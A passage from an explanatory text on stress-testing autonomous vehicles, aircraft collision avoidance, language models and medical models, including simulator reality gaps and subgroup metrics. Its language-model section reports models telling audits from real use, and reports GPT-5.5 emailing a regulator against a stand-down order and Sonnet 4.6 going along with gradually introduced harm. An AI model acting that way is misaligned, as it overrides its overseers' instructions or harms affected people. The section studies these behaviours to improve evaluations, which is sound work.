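The reward lets a learning algorithm solve the problem. A run that ends in failure receives a fixed bonus, while one that ends safely receives −d, where d is the miss distance. Near misses therefore score higher than wide ones, which guides the search towards failures. Every earlier step receives log p(xₜ | sₜ). Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among the runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely.

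Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision by hesitating three times, with a probability of 0.1 each time, or by sprinting at the car, with a probability of 0.00001. The likelihood term adds 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 to the score for the hesitations and ln 0.00001 = −11.5 to the score for the sprint. If the two scores are otherwise equal, the search returns the hesitations.

The solver uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward. Lee and colleagues used a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Their simulator hid its internal state, so the search chose seeds for its random-number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, which lets the search return to any promising moment and continue differently from there. At a moment s, it picks the seed x with the highest value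 of

Q(s, x) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q(s, x) is the average reward from moment s onwards after choosing seed x, N(s) is how many times the search has visited s, N(s, x) is how many times it has tried x there, and c is a constant. The first term favours seeds that have earned high rewards, and the second favours seeds rarely tried. From time to time the search adds a new seed, finishes the run at random and updates the averages. At the end it returns the best run it has seen.

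### A pedestrian crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simple driving program approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The program had the known flaw of ignoring pedestrians until they stepped into the road. For each pedestrian, the search chose six numbers at every step, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's readings of position and velocity. The probability model was a bell curve centred on zero, so the most likely pedestrian kept walking at the same speed in the same direction.

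In this version, a collision scored 0. A run without one lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Each step before the end also subtracted log(1 + M), where M measures how far the disturbance was from the average one, allowing for how much each number in it normally varies. A score closer to zero therefore means a more likely collision. The researchers compared tree search with a neural network that took in the simulation's state and produced a bell curve from which to draw the next disturbance.

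| Starting position | Tree search: simulator steps | Score | Neural network: simulator steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The network found a more likely collision each time. The difference in steps is less impressive than it looks, because the paper multiplies the tree search's average step count by 100 to allow for repeated runs. In the 4-metre case, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, which was less likely than the network's.

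The score of −1.7 is the most useful result in the table. In that case, a pedestrian walking almost normally gets hit because the car doesn't look beyond the kerb, and extending the car's sensing range would fix the problem. In the other two cases, a pedestrian turns and walks into the car. Koren and colleagues conclude that those collisions give the designer no insight. They suggest limiting E to collisions that are the car's fault, which would require a formal definition of blame.

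"Most likely" also means most likely under the assumed model, in which pedestrians ignore the car and their movements follow a bell curve. If a bell curve understates large deviations for pedestrians as badly as Chen and colleagues found it does for drivers, a different failure could be the most likely one under a better model.

### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing was first used in aviation. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the current system, TCAS, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction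 to follow, using likelihoods from a model built on national radar data. The pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and each later one after three.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

The 18% is not a failure probability. In almost six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000, a fifth fewer than TCAS. The search results are useful because they show what causes near-collisions. In several cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the instruction but before the pilot responded, so one aircraft began to climb from below the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from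 the other two, and all three ended up with the same climb rate while still converging. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, but the search found it independently, which is decent evidence that the method can uncover real design faults.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulators and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They started from 2,700 encounters, kept the ten best runs from each, and found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. The 28 came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22, so many of the runs are probably variations on one another. The same method could help test software updates by searching for crashes that a new version causes and the old one avoids.

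### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Koren and Kochenderfer's pedestrian experiment shows how much a search can miss. They divided their five-dimensional space into 32 regions and ran several solvers from the centre of each. Tree search found a collision from 21 of the centres, while a neural network with a memory of its earlier choices found one from 30, so tree search had missed at least nine. A network trained on the whole space found a collision in all 32 regions when it could start anywhere in them, and the most likely collision was not at any of the centres.

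The rule of three doesn't apply to a search for failures, because the runs are not independent samples of real use. If an update cuts the number of failures found from 20 to 5, the car may be safer, or its remaining failures may be harder for that search to find. A search that varies only pedestrians' movements and sensor noise won't find a failure caused by a fallen tree, however long it runs.

### Avoidable and realistic failures

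Newer methods are designed to exclude unavoidable crashes directly. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts a scenario as valid only if the tested car could have avoided the collision. It describes an earlier method, A2CoST, that first finds a collision and then looks for a way the tested car could have avoided it while the other vehicles' paths stay fixed.

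Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, search for dangerous scenarios that are both realistic and avoidable. They trained a model on Waymo's recorded traffic to predict a vehicle's next movement from among 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. The method takes the 20 most probable movements for one vehicle near the tested car and chooses the one that brings it closest to that car while still leaving that car a way to escape. A second network, trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, estimates whether an escape exists.

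This should remove the last-second swerve, but the tests will also never include running a red light at full speed if that is never among the 20 most likely movements. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) also describes how strict realism can make a test too easy. The limit applies to each step separately, so it can still allow very unlikely sequences. If the chosen movement has a probability of 1% ten times in a row, the whole sequence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and adaptive stress testing would rank it very low. The escape estimate also comes from a trained network, so some crashes classified as avoidable may be unavoidable.

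### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced a model that generates entire driving scenes, including what the car's cameras and its lidar would record. Engineers can control it in three ways:

- **Driving actions:** they change what the Waymo car does in a recorded drive, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
- **Scene layout:** they place other road users, alter the road or set the traffic lights.
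- **Language:** they describe the weather, the time of day or a completely invented scene.

The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this lets it simulate events its own fleet never observed. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

A model trained on so much video can plausibly generate realistic images of an elephant. But ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so if the fleet has never encountered an elephant, the model has to extrapolate the lidar signal from other objects. Water is even harder to simulate because a still surface can reflect a laser pulse away from the car instead of back to it. An engineer who finds the generated scene convincing has mostly checked the camera images and may have missed errors in the lidar signal.

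Better evidence would come from comparing simulations with real events that were not in the model's training data. Waymo could leave out all recordings of flooded roads, generate matching floods from descriptions, and run the driving software on both the recorded and generated floods. If the software detects the water at the same distance and brakes at the same point, the simulated flood is accurate enough for testing that response. Engineers could also flood a test track to a known depth, or scan a life-size elephant replica, though the replica would not show how an elephant moves. Realistic images don't establish whether a car would float or lose its grip, which depends on physical forces.

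Waymo's announcement includes many example videos but no measurements of this kind. It says that converting real dashcam footage gives the most realism, which suggests that wholly invented scenes are less reliable. A few months earlier, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* stated that "no amount of simulation" can replicate the range of situations a car encounters when it has full control of the driving.

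Real floods have since allowed a comparison. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on April 20, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo paused its Bay Area service in November during heavy rain, when flooding disabled one car and left another blocking an intersection.

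It is unclear from the recall report whether Waymo had tested the software on simulated floods, so the incident is not evidence that the World Model failed. The car detected the water but slowed down instead of stopping, and the defect concerned faster roads. A useful flood scenario would therefore need to take place on a faster road and test how the car responds to water it has detected. Even a perfect simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac might not have exposed the defect. A good check of the simulator would be to recreate the road from the April incident and run the old software on it. If the simulated car also slowed down without stopping, that would be some evidence that the simulator can predict this kind of failure.

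### Value conflicts for language models

For a language model, a scenario is usually a message or a conversation, and testers can generate hundreds of thousands of them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to find weak points in model specifications, the documents where companies state how their models should behave.

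1. They began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Three language models each took about a third of the pairs and wrote requests in which the two values conflict. One request, for example, asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.
3. The models rewrote each request in two further versions, in which the user clearly favours one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete texts, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios, from which they identified a varied set of 300,000.
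4. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each request, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and scored the answers.

The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations, one for the models' scores on each value. The researchers selected scenarios with a disagreement score of at least 1.5. If all the models' scores were within two points of each other, the standard deviation could not exceed 1, so this threshold guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. Among similar scenarios, the researchers favoured those with more disagreement. Over 70,000 of the 300,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

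To see what disagreement predicts, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three language models judged each answer, and a majority vote decided whether to flag it as non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of the five flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
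| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is not very surprising, since five very different answers are unlikely to all satisfy the same rules. They should also be less likely to all break the rules, yet this became more common as disagreement increased. In the OpenAI set, the share where all five broke the rules rose from 0.7% where disagreement was low to 9.7% where it was high. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the specification, and in some of the cases they read, its principles contradicted each other. For example, one principle was to assume good intentions, while the safety rules favoured refusing.

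The trend is more reliable than the percentages. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and the 9.7% rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough. Filtering for disagreement also misses errors that all the models share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers consider a breach of the specification's rule on presenting any point of view.

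The models that generated the scenarios refused to write about many dangerous topics, so serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented. The scenarios also pair values at random rather than in the proportions found in real conversations, so the 70,000 cases can't be used to estimate how often users encounter such conflicts.

### Can a model tell a generated conversation from a real one?

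People tend to find generated scenarios realistic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that 100 participants gave scenarios for testing language models an average realism rating of 4.10 out of 5, with five people rating each scenario. But a model can still detect differences between a believable scenario and real use, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how realistic audits seem to the models being tested. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates the user and the environment while the tested model responds. They then showed the tested model a transcript of an audit next to one from real use and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the audit half the time. Gemini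 3.5 Flash chose it in 14% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%.

The researchers then had the auditing model write four versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticised each version, the auditor revised each one twice, and the copy picked the most realistic in a knockout tournament. The audits' win rates rose to between 6% and 26%, still far below 50%. For coding tasks, the researchers also ran the tested model inside the software it runs in during real use, such as Claude Code. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

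Making the audits more realistic caused them to drift from what they were supposed to test. The drift was greatest with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms mentioned the purpose of the test in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The kinds of failure also changed. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. The more realistic audits never combined these conditions, so the behaviour disappeared from the results. Sonnet 4.6, which had refused openly harmful requests, more often went along with harm that was built gradually into routine work.

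The higher win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model criticised the messages, chose among them and judged the final transcripts. The auditor may partly have learned what that model rates as realistic. A stronger test would compare the tested model's behaviour in the improved audits with its behaviour in matching real conversations.

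## Do driving simulator results hold on the road?

Simulated crash rates and searches for failures are useful only if the simulated car does roughly what the real one would do. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the matching real situation. If the simulator is easier than the road, the system passes tests that it would fail in reality, which gives its builders false confidence. A simulator that is harder than the road, or just strange, makes the system fail tests that it would pass in reality, and engineers waste time looking for a fault in the driving software when the fault is in the simulator.

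False confidence is usually more dangerous than a false alarm, because people rarely investigate a test that the system passed. But false alarms can also do harm, because a team that changes its software to fix a problem that exists only in the simulator may make the car drive worse on the road.

### Which parts of the test are real?

Engineers can replace the parts of a simulation with real ones, one at a time. They name each type of test after the real part they put "in the loop", where its actions affect what happens next.

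| Test | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | The car, its sensor data and its surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some physical equipment, such as the car's control computer | The sensor data and surroundings, and usually the car's motion |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The software and the moving car | The sensor data, and some or all of the surroundings |
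| Mixed reality | The software, the moving car and most of the sensor data | Selected objects, such as a pedestrian, added to the sensor data |
| Track or road test | Everything, although a track may use dummies | Nothing |

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car might drive around an empty car park while its software receives computer-generated images of a busy street. Instruments track the car's position so the simulator can redraw the street as the car moves. Mixed reality instead adds a virtual pedestrian to the real camera image, so no one is hurt if the car fails to stop.

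### One small car, four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared all of these except hardware-in-the-loop in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used a Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car, with a camera and a laser depth sensor, and built a digital twin that simulated the car and its track. The main track was about four metres square, in a robotics lab where motion-capture cameras tracked the car's position to within a millimetre.

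The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The modular system had separate programs for finding obstacles in the depth data, planning a path around them and steering along it.

The easy course had obstacles on straight stretches, and the hard course had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a different room, with a new background, floor colour and style of lane marking. A run failed if the car left the lane or hit an obstacle.

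| System and course | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
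| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

On the easy course, every type of test gave the right answer, so anyone who checked the simulator only there would have concluded that it was accurate.

On the hard course, pure simulation made the modular system look better than it was and the end-to-end system look worse. In the new room, it instead overrated the end-to-end system. The simulated car finished every run, while the real car left the track every time, on average 37% of the way round. A fixed adjustment, such as halving every simulated failure rate, would not have corrected these errors.

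Mixed reality matched the real failure count in all six rows. On the hard course it also reproduced the modular system's two collisions and two lane departures, with the collisions at the same obstacle. The two failures in the vehicle-in-the-loop test happened in different places from the real ones, so they may have had different causes.

The sequence of tests helps to locate the end-to-end system's problem. Moving from software-in-the-loop to vehicle-in-the-loop testing replaces simulated motion with real motion. This removed some large errors, since the simulated car's left-turn radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, but the system still failed all five runs on the hard course. The failures disappeared in mixed-reality testing, which replaces most of the simulated image with a real one.

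The images were therefore the likely cause. The network had learned from real photographs, so the simulator was unfamiliar to it, the reverse of the usual distribution shift from simulation to reality. On a scale where 1 means two images have the same structure, the simulated images scored 0.21 against real ones and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

### Giving the car the true obstacle positions

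For the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues could test the cause more directly. They bypassed the program that finds obstacles and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, then repeated the hard course eight times each in reality and in simulation.

Given correct positions, the car completed all 16 runs, and the typical distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. (This is the Fréchet distance, which reflects how far apart two paths get when followed from start to finish.) The planner and the steering could therefore handle the course, so the four real-world failures must have come from perception. The problem did not appear in simulation because the simulated depth data were too clean.

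This experiment doesn't show which part of perception failed. The researchers attribute the failures to obstacles that appeared late in the sensor data, but supplying the true positions would also have corrected errors from a noisy sensor or a poor detection program. They could not run the same test on the end-to-end system, which has no separate stage where they could insert those positions.

The tests also used few runs. If a system completes eight runs out of eight, its failure rate could still be as high as 31%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Four failures in eight are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Mixed reality's exact match on the modular system was therefore partly luck. Even if the true rate were 50% in both settings, two sets of eight runs would give the same count only about one time in five. The difference between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5 for the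 end-to-end system is much harder to explain by chance.

### From a model car to a full-size one

The experiment used a model car indoors, so it didn't test the effects of passengers, heavy suspension, rain, low sun or moving obstacles. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems, but of a different magnitude, with full-size cars and industrial simulators. The experiment is good evidence that a simulator can be wrong in both directions, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate of any commercial simulator.

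In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues had earlier compared simulation with tests of a full-size car. At a test site in California, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and went on. The researchers had scanned the site to build its digital twin, then used simulation to choose the dummy's starting delay, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it paused.

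Of eight track runs based on tests that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe. This is decent evidence that a simulator can help testers find real dangers. But the runs covered one kind of encounter at low speed, and the percentages depend on which tests the researchers chose. If a search covered thousands of mostly harmless scenarios, a larger share of its reported failures could be false alarms, for the same reason that most sepsis flags are wrong at a clinic where few patients have sepsis.

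Mixed reality avoids much of the gap between simulation and the road, but it needs a physical car and runs no faster than real time. The small-car study suggests using simulation for early, broad testing and the hybrid methods for checking selected cases. A tester who needs 100,000 runs to estimate a rare crash rate will still need a simulator for nearly all of them.

### When simulators disagree with each other

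Comparing two simulators is cheaper than testing a car on a track. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. At least one of these results must be wrong for a real car on that road, but the results alone don't show which.

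The researchers then searched for failures of three lane-keeping systems. When they searched with one simulator, only 47% of the failures they rechecked also occurred in both of the others. When they searched with two simulators together and kept only the roads where both produced a failure, 70% also occurred in the third. Even agreement between two simulators was therefore a rather weak guide to failures in a third, and its reliability varied by driving system. Failures that occurred in both BeamNG and Donkey recurred in Udacity 99% of the time for one system and 25% for another.

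Some measurements transfer better than others. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes driver-assistance tests repeated in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Of the three measures that guided the search for failures, one gave very similar values in both simulators, another mostly did, and the third often did not. The paper suggests that results agree more closely when a measure doesn't depend on components that each simulator models differently, such as sensors.

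A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) paired a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one for each of two driving systems that also run on full-size research cars. The two simulators matched on whether the car passed or failed in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of these matches were passes. The car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of the 592 scenarios, or about ten. Of the scenarios where it failed in at least one simulator, fewer than one in ten were failures in both.

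For one of the systems, Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplies the true positions of obstacles, the same shortcut that hid perception failures in the model car. The researchers reran a sample of emergency-braking tests that this system had passed in the simple simulator, and it failed 20% of them in the detailed one. The detailed simulator is probably more realistic because it also models the laser sensor and the car's physics, but the study didn't check it against a real car.

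Two simulators can also agree because they have the same flaw. If neither simulates the glare from a wet road, a camera-based system may pass in both and then fail on a real road in the rain.

### When a simulator disagrees with itself

A simulator can give different results when it repeats the same test. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in the driving simulator CARLA between runs with identical starting conditions. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a more recent study in which one third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning the car might pass one run and fail the next.

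One cause is timing. The driving software and the simulator often run as separate programs, and if one is briefly slow, a steering command may arrive a frame later than it did in an earlier run. The car is then in a slightly different place, which changes the next image and command. These differences can grow until the car crosses a lane line.

This randomness is separate from the reality gap, but it makes the gap harder to measure. Suppose a car fails a test 30% of the time, both in the simulator and on the track. If testers run the test once in each, the results will differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, even though the failure rates are identical. Testers need to repeat the test in both places and compare the failure rates.

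### What 235 studies have compared

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 109 target the realism of scenarios and other road users, 105 target sensors and perception, and 62 target the car's own behaviour and movement, with some studies counted more than once. Only seven look at how the car estimates its own position, although a one-metre error can put it in the wrong lane.

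Of the 235 studies, 179 try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. While 222 include some form of evaluation, only 132 compare simulation directly with reality. Another 89 involve no driving system. Such studies can show that simulated images resemble photographs, but not that a car would drive the same way in simulation and on the road.

The review sorts the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use measurements from two or more families, nine from at least three, and three from all four.

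The review doesn't test why so few studies combine all four families, but its other figures suggest some reasons. A study without a driving system has no driving behaviour or collisions to measure. Many others use recorded data, which are cheap and work well for comparing images but don't respond to the car's actions. Measuring all four families against reality usually requires a physical vehicle, and only 76 studies used a full-size one. The work is also spread across computer vision, robotics, software testing and vehicle engineering, whose researchers use different terms and probably measure things differently.

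Using several families helps but isn't enough, because a study could report that its images became more realistic and its simulated car crashed less often without testing whether the first change caused the second.

### Why better images may leave the verdict unchanged

A difference between simulation and reality changes a test verdict only if it changes the car's behavior enough to turn a pass into a failure. The 2026 review describes this as a causal chain and argues that researchers need evidence for each link.

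Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The software takes half a second to react, during which the car covers 7 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared then takes 14² / (2 × 8) = 12.25 metres. The car stops after 19.25 metres, so it passes the test.

If the real car's brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones, the car travels another 1.4 metres. It then needs 20.65 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. Perfect images would not have revealed this error, because it is in the brakes' timing. If the pedestrian had been 30 metres away, the same error would not have changed the result.

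A simulator's images can become more realistic without changing the test result. An engineer might spend months making the brickwork and clouds look real, but if the software detects the pedestrian in the same frame as before, the car brakes at the same point. A standard image score can still improve a lot, because it covers the whole picture and the pedestrian may take up less than 1% of it.

The reviewers therefore call for collections of tests that are each run both in simulation and physically. They want the results to show how often the car passed only in simulation and how often it passed only in reality, with routine cases separated from those close to the pass mark. A single agreement rate hides both kinds of error, as the *SimFusion* results show.

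### Calibration and correction with real measurements

The most direct way to narrow the gap is to calibrate the simulator, adjusting it until its output matches measurements of the real car or its sensors. The match may not hold in conditions that the engineers didn't measure. In the small-car study, the simulated car's turning radius was off by 0.16 metres in right turns but by 0.81 metres in left turns, and the researchers suspect that its makers had calibrated it on right turns.

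Better calibration doesn't always change whether a system passes a test. When the modular system was given the true obstacle positions, it completed the hard course both in reality and in simulation, despite the simulator's steering error. Correcting that error would have made the simulated car behave more like the real one, but it wouldn't have changed any pass or failure on that course. It might have changed several on a track with a tighter left turn.

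Another approach leaves the simulator as it is and corrects the final estimate. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs events from road tests of a self-driving car with simulations of the same events. Each simulation replays two seconds of the recording and then lets the software drive for eight seconds. In its simplest form, the correction works like this:

1. In 100 paired events, the average distance to the nearest vehicle is 2.0 metres on the road and 2.3 metres in the simulator.
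2. Over 10,000 further simulated events of the same kinds, the average is 2.6 metres.
3. The simulator was 0.3 metres too high on the paired events, so the corrected estimate is 2.6 − 0.3 = 2.3 metres.

The full method, called a control variate, also scales the correction according to how closely the paired results follow each other. If their correlation is ρ and simulated events are plentiful, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − ρ²) times the variance from road data alone. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 36% of the road-only value, which is equivalent to collecting almost three times as many road events.

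*Sim2Val* reports a high correlation between simulated and real results for measures such as how well a car stays centred in its lane. That makes the method promising for assessing everyday driving quality, but it is much less useful for assessing deaths or serious crashes, because there are hardly any real ones to pair with simulations.

### Rebuilding recorded streets

Neural reconstruction uses recordings of a real street to build a three-dimensional model that a simulator can show from new positions. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded images.

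Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, tested whether this changes whether a system passes a test. A neural network used camera images to steer a full-size Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre residential street in Munich at 20 kilometres per hour, and completed all three runs. In an ordinary CARLA copy of the street, the same network failed all three runs, getting only 20% to 23% of the way. With reconstructed images, it completed all three.

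Of these remedies, this one provides the clearest evidence that better images can change a test's verdict, in this case by removing a false alarm. But the reconstructed runs matched the real ones less closely than the pass rate suggests. In the reconstructed runs, 67.3% of the recorded positions lay outside the driving corridor, by an average of 33 centimetres, compared with none in the real runs. If the test had required staying inside the corridor, the reconstruction would have given the wrong verdict.

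The real car also never failed in these three runs. A simulator in which every car finished would have matched them equally well, so the study can't show whether the reconstruction would reproduce a real failure. The scene contained parked vehicles but no reconstructed moving ones, so it left out most of what makes a city street dangerous.

*AETHER* (2026) describes a simulator that combines reconstructed camera and laser data with traffic and pedestrians that respond to the car. The paper reports that log replay systematically attributes collisions caused by the simulation to the driving software.

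Generative simulators, such as the Waymo World Model, can depart further from the recordings. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compared a generative simulator with a reconstruction-based one called NuRec and found that both ranked several driving programs in the same order. The paper calls this direct evidence that its simulator is a faithful proxy for the real world. That seems too strong, because NuRec is itself a simulator, which the researchers had compared with recordings.

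A simulator can rank driving programs correctly and still get their incident rates wrong. If three programs have 1, 2 and 3 incidents per 1,000 drives on the road but 10, 20 and 30 in the simulator, the simulator results can be used to choose the best program, but not to decide whether it is safe enough to release.

### Making simulated images look like photographs

Image translation is easier to add to an existing simulator. A neural network redraws each simulated frame in the style of a photograph and is meant to keep every object in place. But it might change something important, such as by adding a lane marking that isn't in the simulated scene or blurring a distant cyclist into the hedge. The driving software would then face a different test from the one the engineers designed.

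Testers would like a measure that detects when this happens. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) examined 13 image-quality measures with two translation models. The measures were not consistent across driving tasks, and the translation models did not transfer well from one task to another. A team therefore can't assume that a translation model or quality measure that worked for lane keeping will also work for detecting vehicles.

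The study didn't test complete driving systems in simulators, so it doesn't establish whether translation corrects pass or fail verdicts. On this point, the evidence for image translation is weaker than the evidence for reconstruction, even though the Munich experiment was small. A fair test would run the same car on a track and in the simulator, with and without translation, and include some situations that the real car fails.

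## How is a model tested across subgroups?

Testing a medical model on real patients' records avoids the reality gap of a simulator, but the model's overall score can still hide a group for which it usually fails, like the dialysis patients described earlier. Scoring each group separately takes only simple arithmetic, but many groups are too small for a clear answer, and the records may not show which patients belong to the group that matters most.

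### Choosing the groups and the metric

Most testers start with age, sex and race, which records usually contain and anti-discrimination law often covers. For some systems, the make of scanner or a patient's first language may matter more. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes an audit designed to cover race, sex, age and 12 social conditions such as insurance, income and housing, because an audit limited to race and sex would miss gaps linked to the others. It is best to choose the groups before seeing any results, because someone who tests hundreds of groups and reports only the worst result will often be reporting a fluke.

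The right metric depends on the harm that an error does.

| Harm | Metric to compare between groups | Cases that count |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people go untreated | Sensitivity: the share of ill people whom the model flags | Ill people |
| Healthy people get needless tests or treatment | False-alarm rate: the share of healthy people whom the model flags | Healthy people |
| Doctors or lenders act on a risk figure that is too high or too low | Calibration: whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome | People with similar scores |

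A model can always catch more sick patients by flagging more people, so sensitivity means little without the alarm rate. For sepsis, Roy and colleagues compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. They prioritize missed cases because delayed treatment can kill. For a model that predicts death in hospital, they also worry about false alarms, which might lead doctors to begin end-of-life conversations too early.

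### What ten ill patients can show

Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are on dialysis, and 10 of those 100 have sepsis. The model flags 8 of the 10, a sensitivity of 80%, compared with 90% for everyone else. To see how much chance could have affected the 80%, a tester can use the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the measured share, n the number of ill patients and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.8 and n = 10, this comes to (0.992 ± 0.314)/1.384, or about 49% to 94%. (The simpler textbook interval would run from 55% to an impossible 105%.) The model might find only half of the sepsis cases among dialysis patients, or it might do slightly better for them than for everyone else.

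The group's false-alarm rate is easier to measure because 90 of its members are healthy. If the model wrongly flags 9 of them, the interval is about 5% to 18%. A group's total size can therefore be misleading, because sensitivity is measured only on its ill members.

How many would it take to detect a ten-point gap? For two groups with sensitivities of 80% and 90%, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196 ill patients in each group.

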